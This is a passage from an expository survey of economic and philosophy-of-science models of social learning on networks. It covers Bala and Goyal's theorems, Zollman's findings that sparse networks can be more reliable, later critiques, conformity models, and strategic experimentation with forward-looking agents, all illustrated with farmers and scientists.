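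The condition relies on harvests from the far tail of a normal distribution, which are unrealistic for real crops. A field has a maximum yield, and a farmer who saw an almost impossible harvest would probably suspect a mistake in the records. The proposition better fits activities that occasionally have enormous successes, as long as such a success is much more likely when the activity is good.

### Starting with a worse action

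So far the optimists have begun with an optimal action. In Theorem 4.2, Bala and Goyal allow them to begin with a worse one, as long as what they learn from it can lead them to the best action. The theorem has one version for cases where the results of one action give no information about the others, and another for cases where they do.

For the first version, suppose there are two new crops whose qualities are independent. Each may have a success rate of 0.45, 0.55 or 0.60. Crop 1's true rate is 0.60 and crop 2's is 0.55, while the old crop's is 0.50. A farmer thinks crop 1 has a 70% chance of a 0.60 rate and a 30% chance of a 0.45 rate, which gives an expected rate of 0.555. The farmer expects a rate of 0.595 from crop 2, and so plants it.

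If the farmer kept growing crop 2, its expected rate would settle at its true value of 0.55. Results from crop 2 don't change the expected rate of crop 1, which stays at 0.555, so the farmer eventually tries crop 1. With positive probability, crop 1 then does well enough for the farmer to stay with it.

This works because the farmer expects a higher success rate from the best crop than the next-best crop really has. If the farmer had given crop 1 only a 60% chance of being a 0.60 crop and a 40% chance of being a 0.45 crop, its expected rate would have been 0.54. That is below crop 2's true rate of 0.55, so the farmer could have grown crop 2 for ever. With these success rates, the theorem requires the farmer to believe there is more than a 2/3 chance that crop 1 is a 0.60 crop.

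The second version covers actions that provide evidence about one another. Suppose two new crops do better in acidic soil, and the soil is in fact acidic:

| | Success rate in acidic soil | Success rate in other soil |
|---|---|---|
| Crop A | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Crop B | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Old crop | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A farmer who thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the soil is acidic expects a success rate of 0.522 from A and 0.520 from B, so plants A. One success with A raises the farmer's estimate of that chance to about 0.63, which makes B look better even though the farmer has never grown it.

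In this version, repeating any action except the safe one must eventually make it possible to tell any two states apart. Each of these actions must also have possible results that favour the true state over all the others by some minimum amount without making the best action look worse. Bala and Goyal note that the conditions on these results always hold when there are only two states. The optimists must initially expect the best action to do better than the safe one, which here means giving acidic soil a probability above 0.5.

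In both versions, a connected society achieves complete learning if it has infinitely many locally independent agents with suitable priors and at most K neighbours each. The theorem does not apply to farmers who start with the old crop because they think every new crop is worse.

In the first example, a farmer who switches to crop 1 after a few bad harvests of crop 2 may never find out how good crop 2 was. Learning still counts as complete, because the definition concerns only what people do in the long run.

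### Successes that the theorems do not cover

Bala and Goyal say they have not fully characterised when social learning occurs. Their conditions are sufficient for complete learning but not necessary, so a society that does not meet them may still find the best action.

Learning is complete on the endless road with three royals, even though none of the sufficient conditions holds. No two farmers are locally independent, no farmer's prior has to be above 0.55, and a single harvest is only weak evidence. In the soil example, farmers who give acidic soil a probability of 0.4 don't meet Theorem 4.2's requirement either, but they still plant A, and its successes could eventually lead them to B.

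A network can also satisfy Theorem 4.1 even if it has a group that infinitely many people watch. Bala and Goyal change the royal family example so that only the farmers on one side of the road's starting point see all five royals, while those on the other side see just their own and adjacent farms. If all five royals fail in the first season, the farmers who watch them may give up the crop. But infinitely many locally independent farmers on the other side have a chance to carry on, so at least one of them is certain to do so. The crop eventually spreads back along the road to everyone, including the royals.

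Sadler's *Innovation adoption and collective experimentation* (2020) studies the same questions for networks of any shape. Agents acquire information about an innovation at a cost, share what they know with their neighbours, and update their beliefs by a myopic rule. Whether they adopt the innovation in the long run depends on the network and their initial beliefs. Networks that share information effectively reach a consensus sooner but are prone to errors, so outcomes are more volatile in dense or centralised networks.

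Sadler recommends that anyone trying to encourage adoption start with people who are disconnected from one another. The three farmers who begin at 0.55 illustrate one reason. Suppose an adviser could persuade only three people in a large district to try a good crop. If those three were close neighbours, one run of bad harvests would be more likely to discourage them all.

The other proposal, which Sadler calls anti-seeding, is to prevent central people from experimenting early on. Sadler argues that the population as a whole may gather more information this way, even though central people's results reach the most others.

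In Bala and Goyal's example of the endless road with five royals, the risk of abandoning the good crop would fall from 1% to zero if the royals had to grow the old crop in the first season while everyone else tried the new one. By the end of the second season, some farmers would have seen six local successes and no failures, so they would still be one success ahead even if all five royals failed on their first attempt. Infinitely many others would have had good luck for even longer, which is why the risk would disappear. A royal who started with a belief of 0.55 would expect to lose only about 0.01 of a harvest by waiting.

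## Speed against reliability in small networks

Bala and Goyal could guarantee complete learning only in infinite societies, but a research field may have only a few dozen laboratories. Any group that small can abandon a good option. Philosophers of science have therefore simulated small groups to see how often this happens on different networks, and how long successful groups take to agree.

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman replaced the farmers with scientists whose links run both ways. The scientists choose between an established method and a new one that may be better or worse. Zollman compares this to the philosopher Larry Laudan's view that scientists should pursue the theory they expect to solve the most problems.

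In Zollman's opening example, four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, give probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better than the old one. Only C and D test it, because their probabilities are above 0.5. Both get disappointing results, each with a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. If all four researchers hear both results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and nobody tests the treatment again. If the treatment is better, there is a 16% chance of this happening. If D had not heard about C's result, D's probability would have fallen only to 0.56, and D would have tested the treatment again.

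Suppose later trials are equally informative. If the four researchers keep sharing everything, they abandon a better treatment with probability 4/9, or about 0.44, the same risk D would face alone. If C and D worked in isolation, the chance that both would abandon it would be about 0.30.

### Faster networks make more mistakes

In Zollman's simulations, the old method succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. The scientists know that the new method's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%, but not which. Each runs 1,000 trials per round. Their initial beliefs are random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A run ends when everyone has gone back to the old method, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

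Learning is hard in these conditions because the odds that the new method is better rise by only 0.4% when successes outnumber failures by one. A batch of 1,000 trials produces, on average, two more successes than failures, but chance typically shifts this difference by about 32 in either direction. As a result, about 46% of batches contain more failures than successes. A single harvest in the farmers' example provides, on average, ten times as much evidence as one of these batches.

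Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each network, with up to about ten scientists. He compared the circle, the complete network and the wheel, which is a circle plus one scientist linked to everyone (a one-member version of Bala and Goyal's "royal family"). At every size, the circle reached the truth most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. With ten scientists and these settings, the success rate was about 97% on the circle and 89% on the complete network. The complete network was the fastest, followed by the wheel and then the circle.

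A short calculation explains the complete network's 89%. When everyone sees the same results, the most optimistic scientist always remains the most optimistic, so the group keeps testing the new method until that person gives up. The limit on a lone farmer's risk, one divided by the prior odds, applies here too, and the actual risk is very close to it when evidence comes in small steps. Averaging over the possible priors of the most optimistic of N scientists gives:

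chance of abandoning the better method ≈ (1 − 2¹⁻ᴺ) ÷ (N − 1)

This is about 0.19 for six scientists, 0.11 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred. A larger complete network is safer mainly because it is more likely to include someone who is very confident in the new method.

The difference in speed comes from how many results each scientist sees. A scientist who starts undecided needs about 2,300 more successes than failures to become 99.99% sure. If everyone uses the new method, a member of a complete network of ten sees ten batches per round and reaches that level in about 115 rounds on average, while a member of a circle sees three and needs about 384. Whole groups take longer, because about half the scientists start with the old method and a run ends only when the most sceptical scientist is sure. As groups grew, the complete network became faster, while the circle and the wheel became slower.

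Zollman's figures are for cases in which the new method is better. If it is worse, scientists in every network eventually return to the old method, and extra links only speed this up. So if the new method is equally likely to be better or worse, the circle's advantage with ten scientists falls from about eight percentage points to four.

### Why bad luck spreads less on sparse networks

Zollman simulated every possible network of three to six scientists to check that the pattern was not limited to three network shapes. Among networks of six, the best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist. The only other measure that significantly improved the prediction was clustering, the extent to which a scientist's neighbours are linked to one another. Groups did better when both were low, which fits Bala and Goyal's emphasis on agents whose sources of evidence do not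 overlap.

Success did not correlate with how unequally the links were distributed. Zollman concludes that the wheel does worse than the circle because it has more links, not because it has a centre. But nobody is far from anybody else in a group of six, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a royal family in a large society where, without one, distant groups could have good luck of their own.

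Zollman also compared the complete network of six scientists with the most reliable network of that size. When scientists using the new method got worse results than expected, about four times as many scientists changed methods in the complete network. When only one scientist still used the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round. Zollman's explanation is that beliefs in the complete network are closer to 0.5, so one more bad result can more easily change someone's mind.

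In a sparse network, a run of bad results stays within one neighbourhood. People elsewhere continue to use the new method, and those who gave it up may later return to it because of the results they get. But good results also spread slowly. Removing any link would have split four of the five most reliable six-person networks in two, while the five fastest were complete or nearly so. Across all six-person networks, success rates were between about 80% and 90%, and average times to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. Among the most reliable networks, a small improvement in reliability could take many more rounds.

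### Stubbornness and transient diversity

In 2010, Zollman published a second version of the model, in which the scientists know neither method's success rate. As described earlier, each scientist's belief about a method consists of two numbers, a and b, which give an expected success rate of a ÷ (a + b). Zollman drew both numbers at random between 0 and 4, so the scientists start with no more confidence than eight trials would justify. The three networks ranked in the same order as before.

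Larger values of a and b make scientists more stubborn. If both are 3,500, a batch with 480 successes in 1,000 trials lowers the expected rate only from 0.5 to 0.4975. A group of stubborn scientists can share all their results without everyone dropping a good method after a few bad batches, because nobody changes their mind that quickly.

When Zollman allowed a and b to be as high as several thousand, the ranking of the networks reversed. In groups of seven, the three networks did about equally well when the maximum was around 3,000. With a higher maximum, the complete network did best, because members of the circle and wheel did not see enough evidence to overcome their initial opinions. Many circle and wheel groups still disagreed when the simulation stopped after 10,000 rounds. Zollman counts these as failures, although some might have reached the truth with more time.

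Stubbornness and sparse links can each help a group of scientists, but together they can keep it divided for too long. The goal, which Zollman calls transient diversity, is for the scientists to use both of the methods they are comparing for long enough to avoid an early mistake, and then settle on the better one.

Zollman's historical example is the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria capable of living in the stomach, but the stain used does not show the relevant species well. Most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it around 1980. Zollman suggests that medicine might have corrected the mistake sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study, or if more of them had been stubborn. If both had been true, doctors might still disagree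 about the cause. This judgement relies on hindsight, however. If excess acid really had been the main cause, dropping the bacterial theory would have looked like good science.

### When fewer links make no difference

Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor’s *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) examines how far these results depend on the numbers Zollman chose. They compared circles with complete networks, varying the new method's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the number of trials per round from 1 to 6,000 and the number of scientists from 4 to 100. They ran at least 10,000 simulations for each combination, and called the circle's advantage in reliability the Zollman effect.

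With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per round, the effect disappeared once the new method was 2.5 percentage points better than the old one. The table shows why. About five of the ten scientists test the new method in the first round, and in a complete network everyone sees all their results. In the table, these results are "misleading" if they include more failures than successes.

| New method's success rate | Chance that one batch is misleading | Chance that five pooled batches are misleading | Circle's advantage |
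|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | 44% | about 8 points |
| 0.510 | 25% | 8% | under 2 points |
| 0.525 | 5% | 0.02% | none found |

When the methods are almost equally good, even 5,000 trials identify the better one only slightly more often than a coin toss would. With a gap of 2.5 percentage points, pooled results almost never mislead the whole group, so limiting who sees them has no benefit.

The effect also shrinks as the number of trials per round rises, as Rosenstock and colleagues found with ten scientists and a success rate of 0.51. Five scientists who each run ten trials per round could all give up after 50 trials in total, but if they each run 10,000 per round, they can't all give up before they have run 50,000. Large batches therefore have some of the effect of stubbornness, because people collect more evidence before they decide.

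In larger communities, the circle is only slightly more reliable than the complete network and takes much longer. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rate and batch size, the complete network reached the truth in 99.12% of runs, close to the 99% that the formula above predicts. The circle reached it in every run, but took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. If an average of a tenth of the scientists on the circle were still using the worse method during those extra rounds, the circle would need more than 20,000 further rounds before its greater reliability made up for the loss.

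Zollman wrote in a footnote that the three networks kept the same order for any setting of the parameters. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the order reverse, and they accept that the circle may always have an advantage, even where it is too small for them to detect. They object that the advantage is too small to matter for much of the range they studied.

They conclude that the network affects reliability only when learning is hard, that is, when the methods are similar, the group is small or each round brings little data. They find it odd that scientists should share less when good data are scarce. They would rather have scientists explore more, hold to their views more stubbornly or require more data before accepting or rejecting a theory, since everyone could then still use all the evidence.

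A problem can be hard even when one method is a good deal better than the other. The farmers' two crops are not almost equally good, but each field gives only one harvest a season, so extra links can still make a small group more likely to give up a good crop. Each farmer then loses a tenth of a harvest every season, while a scientist in Zollman's simulations who settles on the worse method loses one success in every thousand trials.

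### Scientists who explore at random

In the models so far, scientists stop using a method once none of them thinks it is the better one. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, studied scientists who sometimes use the method they think is worse. Each scientist works out which method has the higher average payoff in the results they have seen, then uses that method with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε.

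Rosenstock and colleagues describe the model as having eight scientists on either a circle or a complete network. The worse method always yields 0, while the better one yields an amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 9. Kummerfeld and Zollman measured success by the average payoff over all scientists and rounds, so both slow learning and permanent mistakes lowered a network's score. The circle did better when ε was low, and the complete network did better when it was high. If everyone keeps exploring, no method is abandoned permanently, and more links help people find the better one sooner.

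Rosenstock and colleagues tested this result using ε = 0.05, where the circle has the advantage, and ε = 0.35, where the complete network does. They tried means of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and standard deviations of 3 and 9, and ran 100 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each combination. Scientists used their chosen method 50 times per round. As the mean rose or the standard deviation fell, the gap between the networks shrank at both levels of exploration.

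This is again because easier problems produce fewer misleading results. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9, the average of 50 payoffs from the better method falls below zero about 22% of the time, which makes it look worse than the other. This drops to about 1% if the standard deviation is 3, and to less than 0.1% if the standard deviation stays at 9 but the mean is 4. Rosenstock and colleagues covered far fewer settings here than for Zollman's model, so they have shown that the network effects can disappear, but not the full range of settings in which they do.

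A scientist who explores at random with ε = 0.35 keeps using the worse method in 35% of rounds, even after identifying the better one. Kummerfeld and Zollman were more interested in challenging the idea that science works best when institutions leave scientists alone than in recommending a network. They argue that actively encouraging unpopular, risky research would sometimes improve results.

### What remains of the case for fewer links

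In the 2025 handbook chapter *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman accepts that the benefit of diversity depends critically on how hard the problem is. People are likely to solve easy problems without help, so a group gains little by keeping several approaches in use. Zollman still maintains that diversity helps with hard problems, and counts a sparse network as one way to preserve it, along with strong initial opinions, ignoring certain parts of the community, and confirmation bias. All of these can delay agreement, and some are especially likely to leave a community polarised.

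This is close to what Rosenstock and colleagues concluded. The remaining disagreement is about how much the effect matters outside the models. Rosenstock and colleagues say that nobody knows which real research communities resemble which settings, so people should be less confident that an effect is common if it appears only in some settings. They also point to simulations by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some agents were biased and tried to win others over, and better-connected networks did better.

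A quite different model also supports sparse links. Grim, in *Threshold Phenomena in Epistemic Networks* (2009), simulated 50 agents looking for the best of many hypotheses. Each agent sees how well its own and its neighbours' hypotheses perform, and moves part of the way towards the best of them. When one smooth slope led to the best hypothesis, every network found it in all 100 runs, and the most connected network was fastest. When the best hypothesis was on a narrow peak, a circle found it in 66% of runs, a wheel in 42% and a complete network in 32%.

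A run of bad luck cannot mislead the agents in Grim's model, since they see exactly how well each hypothesis performs. The complete network fails because everyone moves towards the best hypothesis found so far and nobody looks elsewhere. In both models, then, dense networks can settle too early on hard problems, but for different reasons. With 100 runs per network, the gap between the circle and the complete network is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences between the other networks could be.

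Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared five influences on a group's accuracy when theory choice is difficult: network density, community size, the strength of prior beliefs, the way agents learn, and weak ties between parts of the community. They found that reducing the number of links is only one way to avoid settling on a theory too early, and that greater accuracy often requires many more resources. The comparison between 20 rounds and 1,977 shows how large the difference can be. If each round is a year of clinical trials, even a very reliable network may be too slow to help anyone.

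*Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) also finds, in simulations of artificial agents, that the best network depends on the task. Links in these simulations help agents interpret what their neighbours are doing. Groups with many links did better on smooth problems, while those with few did better on rugged ones, which have many solutions that are better than similar ones but not the best overall. Fewer links did not always slow a group down. In one comparison, agents with no links settled sooner than those in a complete network and scored higher, at 0.956 against 0.896.

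*Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of AI agents started from the same initial answers and communicated over different networks. Complete and hierarchical networks improved the most, while circles and sparse networks improved more gradually. But the agents were discussing fixed tasks and did not choose which method to gather evidence about, so a sparse network could not protect them from the mistake Zollman studied, in which a group stops producing the evidence it needs.

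Results on the same network can differ depending on what people share and how they use it. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) cites work by Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic showing that the effect of a network depends on how its members learn from one another. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) found that groups with different evidence could keep favouring different theories when they shared only what each theory predicted, but agreed when they also shared how strongly they supported each one.

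### Scientists who want to fit in

Scientists may also care about doing what their colleagues do. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor added this wish to the model. Their scientists give each method the score:

expected success rate + k × (neighbours who used this method last round − neighbours who used the other)

They then use the method with the higher score. The number k measures how much they care about conforming. If k is 0.1, a majority of one neighbour adds 0.1 to one method's score and subtracts 0.1 from the other's. This outweighs any difference in expected success rates smaller than 0.2.

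Weatherall and O'Connor simulated ten scientists on random connected networks. The better method succeeded 55% of the time and the other 50%, and each scientist ran five trials per round. With k = 0.0005, the whole group settled on the better method in 96% of runs. With k = 0.1, it did so in only 55% of runs, and in most runs some scientists privately disagreed with what everyone was doing. Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century physician, similarly knew that deliberately giving people a mild case of smallpox protected them, but hesitated to do it in front of other English physicians.

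With strong conformity, the group chooses almost at random. When k was 0.5 and the scientists had five methods to choose from, they settled on the best one in 19% of runs, compared with more than 88% when they had no wish to conform.

The network matters much more when people want to conform. In corrected results from 2023, with k = 0.1, scientists on the circle ended up using the better method in 87% of runs, and those on the wheel in 57%. A scientist on the circle whose two neighbours use different methods feels no pressure either way and so goes by the evidence, which lets the better method spread. The scientist at the centre of the wheel has the most influence over others but is also under the most pressure to conform.

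Conformity can also split a network permanently. Weatherall and O'Connor joined two complete groups by a single link. When the wish to conform was strong enough, the groups ended up using different methods in 25% to 50% of runs. The person in the mistaken group who can see across the link learns which method is better but still conforms, so the rest of the group never sees the evidence that would correct them. This cannot happen with Bala and Goyal's agents, who always switch once they know another method is better.

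Weatherall and O'Connor also simulated scientists who occasionally ignore their neighbours' choices and act on their own beliefs. In complete networks of these scientists, however, a strong wish to conform could improve the group's choices. Scientists without this wish all saw the same results and agreed quickly, sometimes on the worse method. When the wish to conform was strong, some scientists kept minority beliefs and occasionally acted on them, which gave the others evidence they would not otherwise have had.

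## What changes when agents plan ahead

Myopic agents never give up immediate expected payoff to gain information, whereas a farmer who plans ahead will test a new crop for longer. But a farmer with neighbours can also wait for them to test it. Bala and Goyal's agents never face this problem, which is known as strategic experimentation.

### Free-riding and encouragement

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the two-armed bandit to several players who face the same problem and learn from one another's trials. Everyone learns from each trial, but only the player who makes it risks a lower payoff. Players therefore free-ride, exploring less because they can learn from others' results.

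Bolton and Harris also found an effect in the opposite direction, which they called encouragement. A player may explore more now to get information from others' exploration sooner. Suppose two farmers see each other's harvests, share the same belief about the new crop, and value each season at 0.9 times the one before. Alone, either would give up the crop once that belief fell below about 0.34. At a belief of 0.33, one more success would raise it to about 0.42, which might persuade the neighbour to plant the crop too. The first farmer would then see two harvests a season while planting only one. That prospect can make the crop worth trying even when a lone farmer would give it up.

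Payoffs in this model fluctuate continuously around an unknown average, so beliefs rise and fall gradually. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, Keller and Rady (2020) studied a related model with players who do not discount the future. These players still free-ride, but there is no encouragement effect. This fits Bolton and Harris's explanation, because a player who doesn't care how soon information arrives gains nothing by making it arrive earlier.

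Free-riding may also matter less when discoveries build on one another. In Li's *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (2021), innovators divide their resources between exploration, which creates public knowledge, and exploitation, which brings private benefits. When knowledge spills over, it accumulates faster, and the prospect of better innovations later gives everyone more reason to explore. Li finds that this can substantially reduce free-riding.

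### When one success settles the question

Strategic experimentation is easier to analyse if a single success proves that the uncertain action is good. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) gives the example of oil companies exploring a new site, where the first big discovery by any of them brings in all the others.

Suppose testing a new technology at full effort costs 1 per unit of time. If the technology is good, successes arrive at random, once per unit of time on average, and each is worth 2. If it is bad, none arrive. Agents discount the future at a rate of 1, so a payoff one unit of time away is worth about 37% as much as the same payoff now.

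An agent who has had a success knows that the technology is good and uses it forever, for a net gain of 1 per unit of time, which has a present value of 1. The first success is therefore worth 3, the immediate payoff of 2 plus the future gain of 1. A lone agent keeps testing as long as 3 times the belief that the technology is good exceeds the cost of 1, so the agent stops at a belief of 1/3. A myopic agent counts only the immediate payoff and stops at 1/2.

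Without a success, beliefs fall steadily:

odds that the technology is good = prior odds × e^(−total effort)

Suppose a lone forward-looking agent starts with a belief of 0.6 that the technology is good. Without a success, that belief falls to 1/3 after ln 3, or about 1.10, units of effort, and the agent stops. The agent misses a good technology with probability 1/3, compared with 2/3 for a myopic agent, who stops after 0.41 units.

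Keller and colleagues studied several players who see everything the others do. They looked at equilibria in which effort depends only on the players' shared belief, and no player would gain by changing strategy alone. If all the players use the same strategy, testing still ends at a belief of 1/3, however many players there are. A cooperating group would test for longer, because each trial would benefit everyone. With these numbers, N cooperating players would stop at a belief of 1/(N + 2), which is 1/4 for two players and 1/12 for ten. Two cooperating players would miss a good technology 22% of the time and ten would miss it 6% of the time, compared with 33% when players act in their own interest.

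Free-riding also slows the testing. A group of two self-interested players starts to reduce its effort when its belief falls to about 0.46, and a group of ten starts at about 0.49.

There is no encouragement effect here. For encouragement to work, a player's trial must make others more likely to explore later, and their exploration must be useful to that player. Only a success can persuade the others to explore, but after a success the player already knows the technology is good and has nothing more to learn from them.

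Players can do better by taking turns. Keller and colleagues constructed equilibria in which players swap the roles of tester and free-rider infinitely often, testing for shorter and shorter periods. No player ever has a last turn, so each always has a reason to test so that the others will too. The group can come close to the efficient amount of testing this way, but it still takes too long to do so.

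### Hidden effort and a single stopping time

The players in these models all see one another. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2024), in *Experimentation in Networks*, placed forward-looking agents on a network and asked how its density affects what they learn and how well off they are. They kept the assumption that one success settles the question, but their agents see only their neighbours' successes, not the neighbours' effort. A farmer may not know whether the neighbours are trying to make a new crop work in the local climate, but will notice when one of them brings it to market or buys a new truck.

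All the agents start with the same belief and reason correctly about what their neighbours are likely to be doing. Such reasoning would normally be very complicated, but Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn proved that each agent's best strategy can be described by a single cutoff time. The agent tests at full effort until that time, then stops unless a neighbour succeeds.

An agent never gains by pausing and starting again without news. If an agent plans to rest now and test later, moving some of that effort forward would bring any success sooner. If a neighbour succeeded in the meantime, the agent would work at full effort later anyway, so the earlier effort would be a useful addition. In Keller and colleagues' model, by contrast, no equilibrium has all players using simple cutoffs. Players see one another's failed trials and become more pessimistic, which strengthens the temptation to free-ride.

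Information from neighbours makes an agent stop sooner, for two reasons. If the neighbours have been testing without success, the agent is more pessimistic. And if the agent expects to learn from them later, there is less to gain from finding out alone. Suppose that, if the technology is good, news of a neighbour's success will arrive at a steady rate b after the agent stops. With the numbers above, the agent stops when:

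belief × (2 + 1/(1 + b)) = 1

The 2 is the immediate payoff from a success. The other term is the future value of the discovery, reduced because the agent might have learned the same thing from a neighbour. With no news to come, b = 0 and the agent stops at 1/3. The stopping point rises to 0.4 when b = 1 and approaches 1/2 as b becomes very large. An agent who expects to hear very soon whether the technology works is therefore no more willing to test it than a myopic agent.

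### The complete network and the line

In a complete network, the agents together do only as much testing as one agent would alone. The last agent to stop expects to learn nothing more from the others, and so faces the same decision as a lone agent. From a prior of 0.6, total effort is 1.10 units however many agents there are. Adding agents speeds up the testing and reduces each agent's share, to 0.11 units with ten agents, but the group still misses a good technology a third of the time.

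In the running example, larger complete networks were safer because farmers commit to a crop for a whole season, so a hundred of them produce a hundred results before anyone can react. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's agents can stop at any moment, so a larger group just reaches the stopping point sooner.

On an infinite line, each agent has two neighbours and tests for about 0.30 units of time, stopping at a belief of 0.38. There are infinitely many agents, so their total effort is unlimited, and if the technology is good, infinitely many succeed. An agent who sees a neighbour succeed starts working again and eventually has a success that the next agent can see, so the news reaches everyone.

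News of a success spreads slowly. If the technology is good and an agent has stopped without seeing any success, the chance that a given neighbour is working stays at 26%. The passing of time makes it more likely that the neighbour has seen a success further along the line, but the neighbour's own lack of success makes it less likely, and the two effects exactly cancel. The chance that an agent has still not seen a good technology succeed is 28% after one unit of time, 3.4% after five and 0.25% after ten.

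The table compares these agents with myopic ones who face the same technology. "Value" is an agent's expected discounted gain compared with never trying the technology. "Missed" is the chance that the agent never finds out that a good technology works.

| Network (prior 0.6) | Myopic: missed | Myopic: value | Forward-looking: missed | Forward-looking: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 67% | 0.20 | 33% | 0.27 |
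| Very large complete network | 67% | 0.20 | 33% | 0.40 |
| Infinite line | 0% | 0.27 | 0% | 0.38 |

Planning ahead changes which network is better. Myopic agents do better on the line, even though news takes time to reach them there, because in a complete network they give up too early. Forward-looking agents test for long enough that the speed of the complete network slightly outweighs its greater risk of failure. Both networks still fall well short of 0.60, the value agents would get if they knew the truth from the start.

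### How many links are best

Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's first theorem covers very large random networks in which everyone has about the same number of links. As density increases, the agents' total information never rises and eventually falls. Welfare, which they measure by the value to the worst-off agent, rises to a peak and then falls.

With a prior of 0.6, agents are sure to find a good technology eventually if each is linked to a vanishingly small share of the population. Their value approaches 0.60 if the number of links per agent also grows without limit, because news then spreads almost instantly. If each agent is linked to a tenth of the population, the value is 0.59 and the chance of missing a good technology is 1.4%. With links to half the population, these figures become 0.47 and 21%.

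The difference between how much agents learn and how much they benefit is clearer when they start out pessimistic. At a prior of 0.4, no myopic agent would try the technology. A lone forward-looking agent would test it briefly and would miss a good technology 75% of the time. In equilibrium, the worst-off agent's value can't exceed 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.20, because any agent who could expect more than that by waiting would leave the testing to others, and someone has to test.

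| Links per agent in a very large random network (prior 0.4) | Good technology missed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0.10 |
| log₂ of the population | 0% | 0.20 |
| Twice as many | 29% | 0.20 |
| Far more, but still a tiny share of the population | 50% | 0.20 |
| Half the population | 68% | 0.13 |
| Everyone | 75% | 0.10 |

For a million agents, log₂ of the population is about 20. With that many links, agents are certain to hear about a good technology, but only after about 0.69 units of time, when it is worth half as much to them. In the fourth row they hear about it immediately, but only half the time. The two networks are therefore equally good for the agents, even though agents in the fourth row miss half of the good technologies.

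This happens because agents adjust how much they test. If agents in a slightly denser network still found every good technology, news would arrive so soon that nobody would want to test. Agents therefore test less, until the chance of getting no news is just high enough to make testing worthwhile.

The second theorem is about networks with a core and a periphery. Core agents are linked to everyone, while peripheral agents are linked only to the core. A star has a single core agent. Core agents see every success at once. They test less than peripheral agents, sometimes not at all, but are better off. They contribute mainly by passing on news, because when a peripheral agent succeeds, they start work and their own successes inform everyone else.

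With a prior of 0.6 and a very large periphery, a single core agent gets a value of 0.60 and each peripheral agent gets 0.38. The peripheral agents' value rises to 0.51 with five core agents and 0.57 with twenty, but if everyone belongs to the core, each agent gets only 0.40. With a prior of 0.4, the agents risk missing a good technology if the core has more than one member. They miss it 25% of the time with two core agents and 40% of the time with five.

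A delay in reporting can have the same effect as missing links. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn consider a large complete network in which agents see others' successes only after a fixed time. With a prior of 0.4, any delay longer than 0.69 units ensures that the group finds a good technology, because waiting for someone else's result is no longer worthwhile. But the agents are then worse off than with a slightly shorter delay, even though the group might then fail to find the technology.

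To judge whether a real network is too dense, they suggest asking whether a farmer would still test a crop after learning that other farmers somewhere had already succeeded with it. If so, the network is sparse, and helping news spread will tend to raise welfare. If the farmer would rather wait for the news to arrive, more links may do harm. They add that practical advice would also have to consider factors outside the model, such as extra profits for the first to succeed or a seed company's subsidies for early adopters.

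### Comparison with myopic learning

| | Bala and Goyal | Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn |
|---|---|---|
| Why agents explore | The uncertain action looks at least as good now | A success would also be valuable later |
| If everyone starts out thinking the uncertain action is worse | Nobody tries it | Agents still test it if they are not too pessimistic |
| What counts as evidence | Good and bad results, usually inconclusive | Successes, each of which is conclusive, and their absence |
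| Why dense networks fail | The same bad results discourage everyone | Others' lack of success discourages agents, and the prospect of their news makes testing less worthwhile |
| Effect of a royal family | Can make an infinite society abandon a good action | The society still finds a good technology |
| Long-run agreement in a connected network | Everyone gets the same payoff | Everyone's beliefs converge |
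| Welfare and timing | The theorems cover only the long run | Welfare includes the cost of delay, and is highest at intermediate density |

Not all these differences come from planning ahead. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn explain that their agents learn despite a royal family because a success is conclusive. Some agents outside the family succeed early on, and bad results from the royal family can't make them doubt the technology. This is an extreme case of the unbounded positive information in Bala and Goyal's Proposition 4.1. Myopic agents who started at 0.6 would also learn in this setting, since each would test for some time before giving up.

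Planning ahead explains why pessimists explore. When everyone starts out pessimistic, the network makes no difference to myopic farmers, but it affects how much forward-looking farmers learn.

Long-run agreement does not depend on myopia. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2009), in *Informational externalities and emergence of consensus*, studied a general class of games in which players affect one another only through information. They proved that all motives for experimentation eventually disappear, and gave conditions under which the players reach a consensus. Intuitively, once nobody has a reason to experiment, forward-looking agents choose whatever looks best now, as myopic agents do, and those who can see a neighbour doing better will switch. A corrigendum (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2024) changed the condition needed for one of the 2009 results.

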